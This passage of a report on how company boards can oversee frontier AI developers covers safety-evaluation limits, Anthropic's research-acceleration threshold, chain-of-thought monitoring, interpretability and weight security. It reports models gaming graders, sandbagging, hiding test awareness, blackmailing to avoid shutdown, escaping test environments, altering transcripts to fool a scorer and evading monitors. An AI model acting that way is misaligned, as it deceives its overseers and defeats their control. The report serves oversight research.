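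David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify on nonprofit governance, made a similar point. He argued that if Altman had released the model without a review and falsely said that none was required, the board could not accept his conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. When Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI, he replied that he didn't need to in order to judge a nonprofit board's duties. He assumed Musk's version of the facts, but his argument doesn't depend on who paid him.

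Technical knowledge still matters, even though these episodes came to light because someone found a missing approval or heard about it from a colleague. If management had ever given the directors an account of a test result that only a specialist could recognize as misleading, it might never have surfaced.

A director who gets proof that a model was approved also has to judge whether the tests behind the approval were meaningful. Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and said the Deployment Safety Board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, got the impression that the board hadn't tried the model, which would have taken an afternoon, and didn't know how easily users could get around its safeguards.

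### The replacement board

According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified that one of his conditions for returning was that the old directors leave and that the new board be "stable" and one that "would work with me". He was therefore helping to shape the body that would supervise him, though a chief executive can reasonably want a board that functions. Taylor, who became the new board's chair, had been texting with Altman and Microsoft's chief executive on the weekend after the firing. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

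In March 2024 OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added three directors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation and sat on Pfizer's board. Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI emphasized their experience in "leading global organizations and navigating complex regulatory environments". It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

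These choices make sense if inexperience caused the crisis. The new directors knew how large organizations work, and Desmond-Hellmann's time at Pfizer had presumably exposed her to an industry that must show regulators its products are safe. The hotline also partly addressed the other diagnosis by giving employees a way to bypass management.

OpenAI's board lost the director who studied catastrophic risk and the one who did machine-learning research, and the new members brought neither kind of expertise. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried at the time because the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Experienced corporate directors are probably less likely to mishandle a dismissal, but they may also be less likely to see why a missing safety review matters, especially when the chief executive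 says none was needed. The board did not have another machine-learning researcher until Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024.

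## How much machine learning must a director understand?

OpenAI's 2023 board included one of the world's leading machine-learning researchers, but he relayed a claim about a missed safety review without checking it. Research-level knowledge doesn't guarantee good oversight, and most board decisions don't require it. This section separates four levels of knowledge and describes what each is useful for.

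| Level | What the director can do | Board work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the vocabulary | Understand terms such as model weights, elicitation and capability threshold | Reading board papers; noticing that a required review is missing |
| Following an argument | Restate management's safety case and name the evidence behind each step | Approving a safety framework; voting on a routine release |
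| Finding the weak step | See which step is most likely to fail, and ask for the evidence that would settle it | Challenging a risk report; deciding whether to delay a release or order an outside review |
| Doing the research | Design an evaluation, reanalyze the data or judge a new method | Weighing a dispute between specialists; choosing outside reviewers |

The third level matters most for constructive challenge. Suppose management argues that a model failed a test of bioweapons knowledge, so it lacks the knowledge, so it is safe to release. A director at the second level can follow this and will probably agree. At the third level, the director notices that the model may have failed because the testers didn't push it hard enough. People can learn to do this without ever training a model, much as a trial lawyer learns to cross-examine a pathologist. But they need to know roughly how developers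 make models. (How many directors need each level is a separate question.)

### How developers train a model

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds an enormous amount of text through a neural network that predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model weights slightly to make the right answers more likely. To predict text about chemistry or computer code, the model has to learn a good deal of chemistry and programming. Developers don't choose these abilities individually, so they have to test for the dangerous ones.

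The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and an automated grader scores the attempt. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more common. This can produce strategies that no human demonstrated, which is part of its appeal. But the grader only approximates what the developer wants. If an executive tells the board "we trained the model to be honest", a more accurate statement would be "we rewarded answers that our grader scored as honest".

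Developers can predict fairly well how much a model's guesses at the next word will improve with more data and computing power, but they are much worse at predicting what the model will then be able to do. One reason is that a modest, steady improvement at each step of a task can look like a sudden new ability. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about one attempt in nine. At 95% per step, it will complete three in five.

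New training methods also break old trends. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tests become "saturated" when models solve nearly everything on them, and then can't measure further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

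When management forecasts that the next model will stay below a threshold, directors should ask for a range and for what the company plans to do if the forecast is wrong.

### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

A model trained by reward may learn to do what its developer intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards.

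The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise more often than the second if the model follows its developers, and less often if it follows its grader.

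They ran this test on checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model). A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents about rewarding completion didn't cause this behavior. It usually kept the promise when the grader seemed to reward honesty.

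The pattern also appeared in trivial choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tilt toward the grader tended to increase during training, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed relatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party, such as users. The method identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

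These checkpoints had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, so the result doesn't show that the version of o3 that OpenAI released would behave this way. Still, they expect the problem to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, and they cite a case from Anthropic's documentation. One of its Mythos models gained unauthorized access to a task's answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

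A director doesn't need to know how the experiment works in detail, but does need to understand that a model can score well on an honesty test either because it is honest or because it has learned where the graders look. If management reports that it found a fault and trained it away, the director can ask how staff ruled out the second explanation.

### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors. If that makes each generation arrive sooner, the company has less time to test each one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework in force last summer, sets a threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed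 much to the research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from computing power or other inputs.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before because its best tests had saturated. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

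METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

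Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its central estimate. But Anthropic disclosed only which side of the threshold the estimate fell on and not how close it was, even though the uncertainty was far larger than the gap.

On November 5 METR published its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They took no payment and didn't try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

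The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup.

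Most of the remaining evidence is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

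In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, because expecting the speedup is enough to meet the threshold. But if the progress Anthropic had observed was already enough, directors would want to know when that happened and whether the August report should have said so. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

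### What directors could have asked in August

Outsiders don't know what Anthropic's directors asked about the August report. A director could have asked the questions below after reading only the public version, and later disclosures suggest that each would have been worth asking.

| Question | Level it takes | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| What is your central estimate behind "not yet by a factor of 2", and how wide is the range? | Vocabulary | Just below two, with more than two plausible |
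| The threshold also covers progress we expect. What do we expect from the next model? | Following the argument | Anthropic met the threshold on expected progress |
| The report covers models up to mid-July. What have staff started using since? | Following the argument | Newer internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely |
| How far does the estimate move if we change the assumptions? | Finding the weak step | From 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's analysis |
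| How do you get from staff productivity to the company's overall progress? | Finding the weak step | Staff reported a speedup of about 12; METR estimated about 2 for overall progress |

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, partly because people voted with emoji. Yet estimates of 12 times and 2 times can both be roughly right.

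Cotra explains why. AI capabilities improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these two equal weight and holds computing power fixed, the speedup in methods is the square root of the speedup in labor, so tripling the pace of methods takes nine times the labor. Cotra allows for good ideas getting harder to find and estimates that it takes around ten times the labor, with a lot of uncertainty.

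The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) pointed out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa's colleagues at METR partly disagree.

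Such questions are easier to write in hindsight, but directors had some help in August. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it. A director could have used that review in the August discussion to ask which objections Anthropic had dealt with.

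### Should directors leave the science to specialists?

There is a serious case for directors leaving technical judgments to experts. Boards meet a few times a year and can't keep up with a field that changes monthly. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. A director with a little knowledge may also overrule staff who know much more. On this view, the board should check that qualified people ran the evaluations, that someone independent reviewed them and that the company followed its own framework. OpenAI's experience gives this view some support. By one account, Helen Toner exposed a false claim about safety approvals just by asking for the paperwork.

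This seems right about the fourth level of knowledge, but not about the second and third. Whether Anthropic had followed its framework depended on whether it had crossed the threshold, and nobody can answer that without deciding what the definition means. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026, after readers said its language could be clearer.

METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which isn't necessarily the "fastest sustained rate" that the policy calls for. Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether that is enough depends on how one reads "plausibly attributable".

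Deferring to specialists wouldn't have settled the matter either, because they disagreed. METR's team wasn't unanimous, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

The directors were better placed than anyone outside the company to get the redacted evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic made the redactions to keep information from competitors, which is no reason to keep it from the board, so a director could go down the table and ask for each missing item.

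## What can safety evaluations and interpretability tell a board?

A director who obtained everything Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment would still have to work out what it proved. Most safety evidence reaches a board as an argument from absence. Management considers the model safe to release because staff gave it many chances to do something dangerous and it didn't.

That argument holds only if the testers brought out the model's full ability and ran enough trials. The tests must also resemble real use, and the model must not have behaved better because it recognized them as tests. Its developers must not have trained it on cases so similar to the tests that it could hardly fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's results in tests before release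 and its behavior afterwards.

Bad evaluation results are easier to interpret than clean ones, which need questioning. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, the board knows that the model is capable of doing so.

### Did the testers try hard enough?

A model that fails a test of dangerous ability may only have needed better tools or more attempts. Suppose it finds a working attack on a piece of software 5% of the time. A test that allows one attempt per task will score it at 5%, which looks reassuring. But an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, and can run each one to see whether it works. The example is realistic. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI agents as strongest where progress is easy to check, and lists finding software vulnerabilities among such tasks.

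A model might also deliberately underperform on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found that models could sometimes do this when told to. As of December 2025, it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

Scores can also be too high. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research (*The Evaluation Differential*, 2026). METR also found cheating in some apparently successful runs of its longer tasks. An answer taken from a key is poor evidence of a model's research skill, though it helps show what the model does when a task is hard.

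### What 300 clean trials prove

If a model has a fixed failure rate, p, and each trial is independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper bound on p at the value that would make such a run only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
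|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So 300 trials without a failure, which may sound like a lot in a board paper, are compatible with as many as 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials can't establish that.

Real trials often aren't independent, which makes the 3/n bound too low. A company may report 300 trials when it has run 30 scenarios ten times each. If the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, those 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

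Developers often use another AI model to check the transcripts for failures, and that model can miss some. If it catches only half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

A larger problem arises when real use contains something that the tests almost never do. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyzes models whose bad behavior depends on a trigger that is rare in testing and common in use. Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in one real prompt in 20, and the model always fails when it appears. There is a 97% chance that none of 300 test prompts will include the trigger. The company would then report a clean result for a model that fails 50,000 times in a million uses, five times what the bound allows. Even 10,000 test prompts of the same kind would miss the trigger more than a third of the time.

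The calculation also treats users as if they arrived at random. An attacker who finds one request that works will repeat it and perhaps share it, so for deliberate misuse the average failure rate matters less than whether anyone can find a failure.

When tests are harsher than ordinary use, the real failure rate may be well below the bound. Management can fairly point this out, but it is then relying on a judgment about how the tests compare with real use. Directors should ask for the evidence behind that judgment.

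### When the tests don't resemble real use

Small changes in a test can greatly change a safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The size of the gap could not be predicted from one format alone, so a company can't apply a standard correction. In separate work on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), UK AISI found a 24-point gap on its grading scale between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts.

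Tests in a chat window are a particularly weak guide to how agents behave, because agents can use tools and act on their own. Anthropic learned this with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Nearly all their safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough when people mainly used models for chat. When researchers gave the models tools and put them in fictional dilemmas, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

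A director can check for this problem without statistics by asking how customers and the company's own staff will use the model and whether it had the same tools and permissions during testing.

### When the model recognizes the test

A realistic test can still fail if the model can tell it is a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) simulated a model working as a research assistant at a frontier developer, with a chance to sabotage safety research. The testers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 to distinguish these simulations from records of real use. Both could, and Opus was slightly better.

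But when the testers ran ordinary tasks through their simulation software, the models did little better than chance at distinguishing the results from real records of UK AISI's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So the software itself was convincing. The models could probably identify the sabotage tests because those tests gave them a chance to misbehave, which any sabotage test must do.

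Those models were answering a direct question about whether they were in a test. They may not notice a test when nobody asks, and a model that notices may not change its behavior. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, from May 2026, offers some evidence on unprompted recognition, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, the tool indicated that Claude was aware of an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, compared with fewer than 1% of real uses of claude.ai. Claude's written reasoning rarely showed this awareness, so hearing that a model never mentioned being in a test gives a director little reassurance. The 26% doesn't show that Claude behaved differently because it was being tested, since programming problems offer little temptation to misbehave.

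Some models act differently when they detect that they are being tested. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, warns that this is already threatening the validity of some audits. One of its examples comes from the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document in which the developer describes the model's tests and results. The experts disagreed about whether honeypots, scenarios staged to tempt a model into misbehaving, provide any meaningful evidence.

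### When developers train on the test

When a test reveals a problem, the obvious response is to train the model on similar cases until the problem goes away. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when Anthropic does this. They began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials across three honeypot tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

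The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept the transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these cut the misbehavior rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this training data.

Those figures alone would mislead a board into concluding that Anthropic had almost solved the problem. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered situations unlike the training data. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much better behaved in general.

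Training on conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice worked better. These conversations looked much less like the honeypots, where the AI itself has to choose. Yet they reduced misbehavior on the honeypots just as much with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on a separate audit. Two versions of a model can therefore both score about 1% on a test while one is noticeably safer in situations the test doesn't cover.

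The same thing happened in a product when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots. The model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training.

The experiments used older models and an older version of the audit, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the problem apparently persists. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

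### METR's study of four companies

Because staged tests have so many weaknesses, it matters how the best-placed outsiders weigh them. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on whether AI agents used inside AI companies could intentionally cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. They also shared non-public information, such as how their staff used the models. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public version, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

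The study covered "rogue deployments", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

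METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how often models misbehave in staged tests, the kind of score a board is likely to see, and relied more on what agents had actually done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in METR's report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping test environments, faking results or covering their tracks. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or make it look finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

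METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, with a researcher acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the company can read their reasoning.

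In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the solutions. At least a week passed after the first misbehavior before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. This fits METR's finding that agents could plausibly start something small. It doesn't contradict the more reassuring finding, which rested on the assumption that the company was already looking.

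Other outside reviews involve much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A board paper could describe both this review and the Frontier Risk Report as "independently reviewed by METR", even though METR tested the models only for the Frontier Risk Report.

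### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

Current models usually work through hard problems in text before they act, and companies use automated monitors to check this chain of thought for signs of trouble. Taylor and colleagues consider the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal available. METR trusts it partly because the models it studied couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a complicated plan would probably show up in the text. The companies also told METR that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look readable.

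Monitoring can work only if a company switches it on. In its report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the system wasn't running at the time.

The investigation that followed shows the limits of written reasoning as evidence. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had expected a scorer to read these transcripts and had looked for ways to alter them. METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. It also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI said the model was no longer available even to its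 own researchers. A board can prevent this last problem by requiring the company to preserve any model involved in a serious incident.

Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR's more reassuring finding was based on models from early 2026, so directors should ask whether anyone has repeated the work on current models.

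Written reasoning is therefore much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a model writes that it intends to deceive its user, the company has strong evidence of a problem and should act on it. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence, because the relevant thinking may never have appeared in the text. It is weaker still if the company has trained the model against whatever its monitors flagged, since the model may have learned only to avoid writing such things down. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes the similar question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

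### What interpretability adds

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. In principle, this avoids the problem of a model writing or behaving differently when it expects to be observed. Three methods are most likely to appear in a board paper.

A *probe* is a simple detector that researchers train on examples. They might record a model's activations while it tells the truth and while it lies, then look for a pattern that separates the two. A probe needs so little compute that it can run on a great many conversations. But because it learns only from the examples its makers had, it may respond to something that merely accompanies lying, or miss a kind of deception the examples didn't include.

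In *steering*, researchers change a model's activations and observe how its behavior changes, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Anthropic's researchers have used it to study evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model. Nanda (2025) noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better there than more complex ones. A director could ask whether the model misbehaved more when staff suppressed its awareness of the test.

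*Translation into text*, the method behind the 26% figure, uses one model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct them from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the information, but it could still be wrong about a detail that matters to the board.

None of these methods can fully explain how a model works. Researchers once hoped for a complete explanation, but two leading teams have moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it would focus on practical problems it could test on current models. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026, focusing on safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explained that fully describing a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was turning out to be feasible.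 Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

That assessment deserves weight because it comes from the people who build the tools and have reason to be proud of them. UK AISI broadly agrees. Taylor and colleagues describe simple probes as starting to enter production and more advanced methods as still too immature for broad safety-critical use. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026), an introduction to monitoring, describes many techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as "poorly understood".

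Interpretability is most useful to a board as a check on other evidence. If a model passes its honesty tests but a probe indicates deception, staff have something to investigate before release. If the model passes and the probe finds no deception, the case for safety is somewhat stronger, provided the probe has caught deception that researchers planted. Management shouldn't present a clean probe result as a reason to do without containment or monitoring.

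### Questions for an evaluation summary

Directors can't repeat the tests, but they can insist that the tests support every claim in a summary. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in a restricted safety claim rather than a score. For example, the claim might be that the model did not sabotage research in 30 scenarios, most of which it could recognize as tests, rather than that it "does not sabotage research". The restricted claim is less comforting, but a board can use it to decide what further protection is needed.

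| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| How did the model do with its refusals removed, good tools and many attempts at each task? | "We tested the version customers will use." |
| How many different scenarios did you run, and how many times each? | A large total, with no breakdown |
| How many failures does the grader miss? | Nobody has planted failures to find out |
| How do these tests differ from the way our customers and staff will use the model? | "They're standard industry benchmarks." |
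| How often did the model recognize a test, and did its behavior change? | "It never mentioned being tested." |
| Which tests did you keep out of training, and did those results improve too? | "The misbehavior rate is now zero," with no separate audit |
| Could the model have reached this result without writing down its reasoning? | "We read the reasoning and it looked fine." |
| Has this probe ever caught a problem that you planted? | "Interpretability found nothing." |
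| What did the outside reviewers see, and who could change what they published? | "It was independently reviewed." |
| Which problems from the last system card are still open? | "Those are known issues." |

The last question comes from Anthropic's experience. In July 2026 the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, after a contractor's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In August, UK AISI reported a further incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards.

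## How can a director judge whether model weights are secure?

A release decision assumes that the company will keep control of the model. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The company couldn't monitor them, cut off their access or fix faults in their copy. It couldn't get the weights back either, because the thieves could keep making copies.

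In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labeling vendors obtained a key that let them go beyond their assigned work and use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic shut this down within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The incident would have been much harder to contain if the contractors had taken the weights, because Anthropic could not have cut them off by canceling a key.

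The claim that model weights are secure means little until management says which attackers they are secure against. The same defenses can keep out a criminal gang and fail against a foreign intelligence service, so an executive who is thinking only of criminals can sincerely call the weights secure when an intelligence service could steal them.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for judging the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A system's security level depends on the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

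| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate, or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state hacking organization on a routine operation |
| 5 | The world's most capable such organizations, on a top-priority operation |

The scale measures a company's defenses against attackers' abilities, so a company's rating can fall even if its defenses stay the same. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers in a bug-hunting program used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT systems. A rating from 2024 is therefore probably too generous now.

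Later work has mostly extended the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of a level 5 standard for AI data centers. A task force is also working on level 5, with more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centers and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In 2025 one of its leaders said the aim was to make level 5 an option for American developers within three years (transcript in *Security*, 2025).

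RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds a parallel five-level scale for know-how, the methods that make AI systems better. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. A board that hears only about weights won't know how well the company protects its know-how.

### What developers claim to stop

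METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers commit to protecting their weights from "increasingly sophisticated adversaries" as their models become more dangerous. A director can't tell from that phrase which adversaries the company can stop today.

Anthropic has been more specific about its current protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary for security specialists, they are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers.

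In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the exclusion for "sophisticated insiders" covers any insider who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. That could include many ordinary researchers. Before this version took effect on May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The wider exclusion took effect eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4.

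Anthropic gave two reasons. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried mainly that many people would use an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated AI research, it worried mainly that models would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require a theft.

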